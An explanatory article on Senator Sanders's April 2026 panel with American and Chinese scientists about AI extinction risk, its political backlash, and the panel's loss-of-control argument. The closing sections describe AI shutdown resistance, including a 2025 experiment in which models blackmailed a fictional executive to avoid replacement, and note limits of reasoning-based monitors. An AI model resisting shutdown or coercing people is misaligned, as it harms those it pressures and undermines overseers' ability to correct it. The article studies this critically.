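# Bernie Sanders's April 2026 panel of US and Chinese scientists on the existential threat of AI

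## What happened on April 29, 2026, and what led to it

On the evening of Wednesday, April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion, "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", at the US Capitol. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, sat beside him. Xue Lan, who chairs a state-backed Chinese committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined by video from China. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was livestreamed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Congressional staff and progressive activists made up most of the audience, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation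 with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

Chinese accounts date the event to April 30 because Sanders began at 7 p.m. in Washington, which was 7 a.m. on Thursday in Beijing. The fullest record is a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, an article in Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter about China. It uses the Chinese date but wrongly calls it a Friday.

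This was Sanders's own event, not a committee hearing. In his Senate office's announcement, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, he wrote "I'm bringing together leading AI scientists" and named no committee. Sanders chose the guests and asked the questions himself, whereas at a hearing a committee chooses the witnesses, members of both parties question them, and the committee keeps an official record. Nobody in the transcript takes an oath, so the speakers' remarks are not sworn testimony. No other senator speaks, and none who doubted the remarks had a chance to challenge them.

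Sanders asked the whole panel whether the best-known warnings of extinction were justified, but only Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger answered. He then asked Xue about the state of international cooperation. The press accounts contain small errors, such as Broadband Breakfast's report that all four panelists considered the warnings justified.

Much of the evening concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans by a wide margin at nearly every mental task. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, it does not yet exist. The speakers feared that building it would create an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They thought this could happen through loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Krueger told the audience that the worry was about AI agents, which take actions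 over many steps on their own, and not chatbots, which only answer questions. Krueger also described alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, as an unsolved problem.

### Three public statements

Sanders introduced Tegmark and Krueger by citing the open letters they had started. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit Tegmark leads, published his letter first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.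 More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but the pause never happened.

Sanders has cited this letter often, sometimes loosely. On the panel he attributed it to "more than a thousand leading AI experts, including people like Elon Musk", although Musk is an executive, not a researcher. Sanders's bill is more accurate because it mentions business leaders among the signers.

The second statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence published on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. Meta's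 leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement commits nobody to any policy, which helps explain how executives building the technology could sign it.

Krueger, Tegmark and Zeng all signed too. Zeng had also signed the pause letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that studies AI risk. Sanders credited Krueger with initiating the extinction statement, as does a funding proposal for Krueger's own organisation. A 2023 news report carried by PBS described him only as an academic who "helped push for the letter".

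On October 22, 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released a third statement that asked for much more. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The pause letter had asked for six months, but this statement set no time limit. It was also narrower, because developers could still build AI that falls short of superintelligence. It did not specify how to measure consensus or buy-in.

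By the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. On the panel, Zeng described the statement as one he, Tegmark and Xue had put forward together. He did not mention Krueger, who campaigns for much the same goal.

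Along with the statement, the institute released a national poll that seems to be the source of Tegmark's claim on April 29 that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The claim overstates the result. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports that 5% of respondents supported the current state of unregulated development, but some of the other 95% may have had no view. A better guide is the clear majority, 64%, who said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

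### Tegmark and Krueger

Tegmark is a professor at MIT, where his research group spent years on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal parts produce its behaviour. He helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and is its president. The institute has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. In March it joined conservative and progressive groups in announcing "pro-human" AI principles. Tegmark has also pushed for laws to protect children from AI products, as Sanders noted on the panel.

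Krueger came to the subject as a student. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he found Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and concluded that this approach to AI might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction. He found that almost nobody was thinking about it, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He later taught at Cambridge and helped set up the British government's AI institute, one of the first of its kind. Since leaving, he has called many of the methods in use "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

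Krueger's new nonprofit is called Evitable, the opposite of inevitable. Its stated mission is to organise the public and "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence". It sums up its message as "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". In the launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger called it "a bold bet that society will reject AI". In its funding proposal, Evitable said it aimed to make the 2026 midterm elections a "referendum" on whether to keep developing the most advanced AI.

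Both panelists in the room were researchers who also ran campaigns for the kind of limits under discussion. Zeng told the audience that all four guests came "from science and science policy", which is accurate but leaves out the campaigning. The campaigning is no reason to distrust Krueger on the state of alignment research, where other specialists can check his claims, but it matters more for what the two men said about politics and public opinion, as the 95% figure shows.

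### Sanders and the data center moratorium

Sanders had campaigned against the power of billionaires for decades before he took up AI, which he first approached as an issue of work and wealth. On December 16, 2025, he called for a national moratorium on building data centers, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI models. According to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025), he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. In a short video described by Tom's Hardware, he asked who was pushing AI and what it would do to the working class, and he worried about children who turn to chatbots for emotional support, but none of his three points was about extinction.

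In February 2026 Sanders travelled to California, where he and Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, met technology executives whom they declined to name. On February 20 the two men held a town hall at Stanford University titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?" (San José Spotlight, 2026). Sanders told the students that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale of what was coming, and he urged lawmakers to "slow this thing down", according to Gambino's report for The Guardian, *‘Slow this thing down’*. The report also shows how isolated Sanders was. Khanna shared his alarm but did not want a moratorium, preferring to "steer" AI with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient use of water at data centers.

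Local governments moved faster. When Denver's mayor announced a data center moratorium three days later, Sanders recalled in his Senate office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had first seen his own proposal as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea". By late March, his office had counted more than 100 communities with their own moratoriums. By then he had also posted a video of experts discussing how AI could lead to human extinction (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

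Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced it with him but didn't introduce the House version until June 24, after the panel. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. It covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has either liquid cooling or equipment racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each.

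The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to make sure that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains, and policies would have to be in place to prevent AI from displacing jobs.
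- New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities affected could refuse them.

The bill is an indirect safety measure. Existing data centers would keep running, so companies could keep training models with the chips they already have. The bill does not forbid superintelligence; Sanders proposed a permanent ban on that only in September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Most of the bill's conditions concern jobs, bills and the environment. It was also unlikely to pass from the start, because most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea, as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement.

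After introducing the bill, Sanders made his case in The Wall Street Journal. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* covers jobs, loneliness, privacy, democracy and the environment before the danger to the human race. Sanders did not mention China. His last line was that "the future of AI must be decided by the American people".

A moratorium in one country would leave others free to keep building, a problem apparent in the bill's own findings. Sanders quotes Hassabis and Amodei there as supporters of a slowdown, but each had made his support conditional on other countries slowing down too. To put pressure on other countries, the bill would ban the export of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale AI training, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would affect American allies as well as China. In *Sanders,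 Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's Senate office, the two sponsors presented this as a way to stop a global race. Five weeks later, Sanders called for dialogue at a panel where two Chinese scientists appeared on screen.

### The race framing in Washington

That request went against the dominant view in both parties, that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them will win. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* treated the panel as a break with this view. People who hold it often describe the choice as one between powerful AI in democratic hands and powerful AI in authoritarian hands, and many of them conclude that a rule that slows American companies helps Beijing. Sanders said on the panel that AI companies use this argument even against laws to protect children. Krueger said that when he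 urged people to slow down, the two replies he heard most often were "what about China?" and that nothing could be done.

People on the left and right were already worried about AI. Tegmark joked about a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition", and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking. Far fewer people were willing to work with China. Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician then asking for serious international cooperation on the risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that promotes AI safety to conservatives, told Axios that Washington must talk to Beijing about AI "from a position of strength" because the Chinese Communist Party is an adversary.

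Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". But the Trump administration was preparing for a summit between the president and China's president, Xi Jinping, and AI safety was expected to be on the agenda. Sanders told the panel that he was "surprised and delighted" to read about it.

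## Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and the objection to inviting them

Critics attacked Sanders before the panel began, mostly over the two guests joining from China, Xue and Zeng. Both are academics who also advise the Chinese state. Their American critics treated them as agents of the Chinese Communist Party and Sanders presented them as leading AI scientists, but neither description fits well.

### Xue Lan

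Xue is a scholar of public policy, not a computer scientist. He took an engineering degree in Changchun, two master's degrees at the State University of New York at Stony Brook and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow. He finished the doctorate in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the World Economic Forum. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, a master's programme that draws about 80% of its students from outside China, and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance. The Org's *Xue Lan*, a company-profile page, lists him as an independent director of the computer maker Lenovo, which nobody mentioned on the panel.

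Two of his posts connect him to the government. He chairs the state-backed National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, and he is a counselor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Brookings, the World Economic Forum and a 2026 conference biography from the University of Hong Kong all list him as a counselor, although such biographies usually come from the person they describe. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), calls him "an important external adviser" to the State Council. "External" means that he advises the cabinet from a university and holds no office in it.

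Xue had worried about loss of control well before Sanders invited him. He signed two of the three statements that Singer and colleagues count from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts have warned of existential risk. In 2024 he co-wrote an article in the journal Science that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

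### Zeng Yi

Zeng, the AI researcher of the two, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on AI modelled on the brain and on AI ethics and safety. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to *Professor Yi Zeng*, a biography published by the British research programme RAI UK. Singer and colleagues compare the institute to a national AI safety institute, but at city level, and report that it appears to test Chinese models. Zeng sits on Xue's committee and on a national subcommittee for AI ethics.

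Much of Zeng's standing abroad comes from his work with the United Nations. He served on the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* lists him as a nonresident senior fellow of the institute, which does disarmament research for the UN.

On July 18, 2023, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng, not Xue, briefed the members, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, nobody had found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. In the long term, people had "not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind",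 and finding an answer might take decades. He wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons, and he proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI. Zeng gave this warning almost three years before the panel, so he did not adopt it to suit Sanders.

### What the advisory posts involve

The governance expert committee is under the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to a Tsinghua University biography of Zeng. In 2021 it published ethical norms, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue told the panel that the committee's principles provided "some general guidance" and that laws and regulations followed. Government bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China write the binding rules. A committee member can propose ideas to officials but cannot issue a regulation or commit China to an agreement.

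That access can still be valuable. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main route for policy ideas to reach China's leaders, and Tsinghua as especially well connected. Xue and Zeng helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which debuted in Paris in February 2025. Two months later the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues see signs that the association's experts may be influencing the leadership. But they also describe these experts as a minority in a policy community focused mostly on growth, and in mid-2025 they found that the association had not yet led to serious safety rules in China.

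Scholars with this access also depend on the state. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. Scholars can speak bluntly about the dangers of AI. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao told the audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng's support for a ban on superintelligence also goes further than the policy of his government, which puts innovation first. Criticising that government is harder. On the panel, Krueger told a sitting senator that the US government had done "essentially nothing" and called the Senate's silence "appalling". The harshest remark either Chinese guest made about Beijing was Xue's concession that its system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems here and there".

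Zeng has also publicly supported official messages. In October 2025 he appeared in a programme on China's state broadcaster about the Global Governance Initiative, Beijing's plan for reforming international institutions. According to CGTN's *Expert* (2025), he argued that groups such as the G20 and BRICS handle their own problems but only the UN can coordinate their efforts. The Chinese government also prefers to discuss AI at the UN. Zeng has advised several UN bodies and may well believe what he said, but viewers cannot tell whether he would have been free to argue the opposite.

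### The attacks of April 27 to 29

On Monday, April 27, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on X that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus and barred the founders from leaving the country during its review. He complained that Sanders wanted to give the same China "a seat at the table", according to Fox News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has since called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy", accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning".

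By Wednesday morning a clip was circulating in which Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security", as the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) reported. Crawford cited Sanders's visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and claimed that he "embraces Chinese communism". The news aggregator Particle News links the remark to the panel, but Crawford does not mention Xue, Zeng or AI in the words quoted. The reasons he gave were ideological. He pointed to nothing that the guests had done or might learn, though his warning could sound informed because the committee's chair sees secret intelligence.

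Conservative outlets focused on the guests' employers. Fox News stressed that the science ministry backed Xue's committee. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, in the Daily Wire, described Tsinghua as a partner of the Chinese military with links to cyber-espionage. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*, an article about Chinese state media, called the two men "CCP-backed academics" and presented an early version of the later claim of a coordinated foreign campaign. In an undated Fox interview, Senator Dave McCormick called the panel "crazy" given China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft.

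Some of the critics had money at stake. Nathan Leamer, who heads the group Build American AI, wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" join his event by video. He also shared a post that called the event an endorsement of "America's surrender to China". The newsletter NonZero traced his group's backing to Leading the Future, a political fund. Its donors include Andreessen's firm, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the defence contractor Palantir, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. Stoll quoted Andreessen and Lonsdale against Sanders without mentioning the fund.

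NonZero's writer compared these attacks to McCarthyism, the American hunt for communists in the 1950s, but granted that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired. The comparison fits Crawford's remarks and the talk of surrender, but it is unfair to Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but would not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. The donors' interests explain why some of the attacks were so loud but do not settle whether the critics had a point. Three different complaints recurred in the coverage: that the guests speak for their government, that a senator should not give them a platform, and that the United States alone should set the rules for AI.

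### Whether the guests speak for Beijing

The best evidence for this complaint is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Fox News mentioned only in passing. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear, but Singer and colleagues find its claim to have official support credible. MIRI lists both Xue and Zeng among the association's leaders, so their discussing AI safety on an international panel is close to what China set it up to do. Fox News also cited an interview with TIME in which a man it calls "Li", evidently Zeng, described himself as "highly involved in policymaking". When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue answered much as an official might, concluding that China's rules had supported the country's AI progress "in a balanced way".

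There is good evidence against the objection. At the Security Council in 2023, Zeng offered what he called "my personal view", and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave the government's position separately. On Sanders's panel, neither Xue nor Zeng claimed to speak for the government. Their main warning was also not a Chinese talking point, since Hinton, Bengio and the two panelists in Washington all make it too. I think the fairest description of Xue and Zeng is semi-official, because they have influence in Beijing and reasons not to embarrass the government, but no authority to speak for it.

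Sanders could have told his audience more about this. He named the governance expert committee when he introduced each man, but did not explain that it advises a ministry. He left out Xue's State Council post and called him a senior fellow at Brookings without adding "nonresident". When Zeng later urged scientists to keep "a very independent role", viewers had not heard enough to judge how independent he was himself.

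The Daily Wire's claims are weaker than they look. Stoll wrote that Tsinghua "works hand in hand with the Chinese government and military" and has links to spying campaigns against the United States. Her example is from 2018, when Chinese hackers targeted networks in Alaska before, during and after trade talks between China and the state's governor. She is right about the government, as the work of Singer and colleagues confirms. But she does not explain what the university had to do with the hacking, and she does not connect either guest to the hacking or to any military project. Zeng does not work at Tsinghua. Stoll also describes him as an advocate of "scaling back AI", although he told the panel, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI."

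A critic could have raised a better documented security concern. The Tsinghua University biography lists Zeng as director of a research center at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US government has since put on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply. The academy and a government research center that serves the Chinese military industry both belong to the safety association. These ties would be a reason for caution about joint laboratory work or shared software, but they matter much less for a livestreamed conversation in which nobody discussed anything secret.

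### Whether a senator should give them a platform

Even if Xue and Zeng were sincere, a critic could object that an event at the US Capitol gives respectability to a government that does not reciprocate. Harrigan's example of Manus supports this objection, because it shows Beijing guarding its own AI industry closely while its advisers call for openness and cooperation. The format was also easy for the guests, since Sanders agreed with them from the start. A week later Xue's institute published its own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which describes "a joint warning" and "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars". It does not mention that Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger about how superintelligence might turn out.

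Harrigan went too far, however, when he claimed that Sanders wanted the Chinese to "help decide how America handles the same technology". The panel decided nothing, and the guests did not ask Congress to pass or reject any bill. Bessent's complaint has the same flaw. Xue described Chinese regulation because Sanders asked him about it, and he did not tell Americans to copy it. As for the charge of surrender, the export ban in Sanders's data center bill would affect China too.

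Other Western hosts had made the same choice. Britain caused a row by inviting China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Such contact may also have brought ideas to China. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panelists to speak favourably of creating an AI safety institute of their own, and the association appeared eight months later. Singer and colleagues trace the association partly to such exchanges, though they do not credit Tegmark with it, and Chinese experts had their own motives.

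Sanders replied to Bessent and Andreessen a few hours before the panel. "If President Trump can sit down with President Xi", he told reporters, then leading American and Chinese scientists could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He accepted that the two countries compete over technology, but denied that this ruled out cooperation on safety. His reply rebuts the idea that talking to Chinese people about AI is disloyal in itself. It is weaker against a critic like Sobolik, because a president negotiates for the country and can demand something in return, whereas Sanders had nothing to trade and gave his guests a friendly audience. But a conversation among scientists commits nobody to anything, so it also risks less than a summit.

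Krueger answered the objection by arguing that people should keep talking. He did not get the chance to say so when Sanders asked what lessons history offered, but he made the argument in writing soon afterwards. He does not regard China as the enemy, and the language of its fiercest American critics reminded him of the months before the Iraq war. He added that even someone who sees China as a mortal enemy has reason to talk. A colleague from a country that had been through a civil war had told him that people there, including some whose relatives had been tortured and murdered, kept talking to the other side so that it would not happen again.

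The comparison with Iraq is weak because the American government went to war over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, while China's AI industry is real and strong. The colleague's point is sounder because it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other, only to want to avoid the same disaster. But it supports contact in general, and doesn't settle whether a public event with a sympathetic host is a good form of contact. Tougher questions would have addressed much of Sobolik's objection without excluding anybody.

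### Whether the United States alone should set the rules

Bessent's larger claim was that the real danger was another country setting a global standard. The case for this is partly that technical standards carry political values. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has argued that if the United States falls behind, other countries will build Chinese systems into their economies, along with the censorship he says those systems enforce. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, warned in February that an adversary's technology could become "a strategic chokehold".

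Chinese law gives this worry some support. Rules issued in 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to carry out safety assessments, which Singer and colleagues found focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. An American official who agreed to common "safety standards" without defining the term could end up endorsing a definition that includes censorship. Fox News was also right that the guests' approach would give China a bigger part in writing global rules, though that is true of any rules China helps to write.

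But an American standard, like Sanders's moratorium, does not bind a Chinese company working in China. Washington can restrict exports or try to stay ahead, but it needs Beijing's agreement to do more. Neither guest proposed that China set the standard. Xue suggested that American, Chinese and other scientists develop safety standards together. The Washington Post's editorial board attacked the hope of such cooperation as a dangerous fantasy, a different objection from Bessent's.

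Bessent's position soon looked less absolute. In May, at the time of Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, he announced that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said China was interested because the United States was ahead. His statements are consistent with a belief that officials should do the talking, and from a position of strength, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that hearing from foreigners on the matter threatens safety.

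### AI as a tool of political control

The most obvious gap in the conversation was AI's use for political control, and the critics made little of it. A reader who commented on the Pekingnology transcript noticed that nobody had raised the use of AI by a ruling elite to make its power permanent, and suggested asking a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square. In his opening remarks Sanders warned that AI could analyse every email, phone call and purchase that people make, but he was talking about Americans' privacy, and he never asked his Chinese guests about surveillance or censorship in their own country. By contrast, Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* reports that when the Council debated AI in 2023, with China present, the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

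Xue and Zeng could hardly have answered frankly. A counselor to the State Council who criticised party censorship on a livestream from the US Capitol would risk his position, and perhaps more. Zeng has warned, as even Stoll acknowledges, that AI drives mass surveillance and discrimination, but a general warning is much safer than naming the Chinese police. So the two men are more useful witnesses on loss of control, where scientists elsewhere can check what they say, than on how the Chinese state uses AI.

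The panel came closest to the subject in a question about children. Xue replied that China had rules to make online information safe for them, and mentioned recent regulations to ensure that information "would be accurate and be true". The Chinese authorities that enforce such rules also decide which political facts people may read. Sanders thanked him and turned to Tegmark.

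## The panel's argument that AI could escape human control

Sanders asked Krueger and Zeng to explain to viewers who were not AI scientists how AI could become independent of human control. Their answers and Tegmark's additions form one argument, although nobody on the panel laid it out in order. The argument is based partly on what researchers have observed and partly on reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

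### The argument, step by step

Krueger began by saying that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do everything people can do, including working for long periods without human oversight. The companies state this goal openly, so it is the least disputed part of the argument. He added later that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code and are trying to automate the research that produces better AI.

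The field's main approach to controlling such a system is alignment, which means giving it the right goals. Krueger said that nobody can do this reliably, that developers cannot tell whether they have succeeded, and that getting the goals almost right might still not be enough. Tegmark explained the difficulty by contrasting today's systems with the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Programmers wrote that computer's rules, but companies "grow" today's systems by feeding huge amounts of data and computing power into a fairly simple design, and abilities emerge that nobody programmed or fully understands.

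Krueger then argued that a powerful system with the wrong goal would not let people shut it down. Tegmark credited this idea to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who published it in 2008. Suppose a system has a chance *p* of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a smaller chance *q* if people switch it off. Preventing the shutdown improves its chances by *p* − *q*, so a system that pursues only that goal will resist whenever resisting lowers its chances by less than that amount. This holds even if the goal is harmless and the system has no fear of death.

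Tegmark overstated this by saying it applies to "any goal". A system gains nothing by resisting if it has already finished its task, or if another copy can finish it equally well. A system that also values obeying its operators loses something by resisting. Omohundro's paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, makes a more limited claim, that such tendencies will appear unless designers counteract them.

To explain what would happen next, Tegmark told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see which species was in the cages. Krueger pointed to the species that humans have wiped out, often by destroying their habitat for an unrelated project. He expected people to lose their relevance first, then their power over the future, and finally the resources they need to survive.

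| Step | Support offered on the panel | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are building agents that work without oversight | The companies' stated aims | Evidence |
| Nobody can reliably give an agent the intended goals | Krueger's account of his field | Evidence about current methods |
| Nobody can reliably detect a wrong goal | A show of hands among researchers; Tegmark's decision to leave the field | Evidence, mostly expert testimony |
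| A capable agent with almost any goal has reason to resist shutdown | Omohundro's reasoning; a blackmail experiment | Inference, with some experimental support |
| A more capable species displaces a weaker one | Zoo animals and extinct species | Analogy |

The analogy is the weakest support in the table. Humans' abilities give them power over tigers, but tigers never had the control over humans that people have over AI systems. People design these systems, choose what they learn and own the power stations they run on. Krueger would reply that designing a system helps only if the designers can set and check its goals, so the last step depends heavily on the two steps about alignment.

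Zeng and Tegmark also described a slower way to lose control that does not require an AI to resist anyone. Zeng first asked whether people give decisions to AI "in the first place". With older systems, a person decided whether to use the output. Agents skip that step, and they can act too fast for anyone to spot the danger. Tegmark predicted that companies and countries would hand more and more decisions to machines to compete. People might then be unable to take those decisions back. This argument relies on fewer assumptions about machines' goals, but the panel spent less time on it.

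### Whether anyone can look inside and check

Krueger supported his claim that the detection problem is unsolved by describing a recent workshop that Tegmark had helped organise. Krueger asked the researchers there who thought they had solved it, and nobody raised a hand. This adds little, because people who attend a workshop on an open problem are unlikely to say it has been solved. Tegmark's testimony is more striking. He had researched mechanistic interpretability for several years and organised a large conference on it at MIT, but had decided to stop. He thought companies were much closer to building something uncontrollable than researchers were to understanding it.

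Two of the leading company teams have also stopped treating a full explanation of models as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems in 2025 (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. It used to try to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact, but now favours work likely to improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

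Both changes support Tegmark's view of how hard the problem is, but the two teams have stayed in the field. Lindsey argues that interpretability has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning will miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Partial understanding can be useful, but it falls well short of the guarantee that Krueger said was missing.

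### The blackmail experiment

Tegmark said Omohundro's prediction had been "just theory until quite recently". He described an experiment in which an AI learned it would be shut down at 5 p.m., searched the company's email and found that the CEO responsible was having an affair. Tegmark said no one had told the AI to use blackmail, but it threatened to tell the CEO's wife and colleagues about the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

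Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers first placed the company's model Claude Opus 4 inside a fictional firm and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that the firm was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers had left the model two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. They then tested 16 models from several developers in various similar scenarios.

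Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. At least one other model did so in only about 12% of runs, so the 79% that Nolan calls the lowest rate can only be the lowest of the five she lists.

Tegmark was right that nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone. He called the test an experiment but did not mention that the researchers had invented the company and the affair, or that they had closed off nearly every other way for the model to keep running. The researchers themselves wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives.

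The result was also out of date by the night of the panel. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026).

Nine days after the panel, Anthropic researchers published an explanation of why the earlier models had failed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. The model seems to have treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

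That weakens the experiment as evidence for Omohundro's argument. A model that follows the plot of a science fiction story differs from one that works out that it must survive to reach its goal, even if both send the same threatening email. The Next Web objects that the harm is the same either way, which is true for the victim. But the difference matters for predicting what models will do, because developers can change what a model learns from stories more easily than the logic of pursuing a goal.

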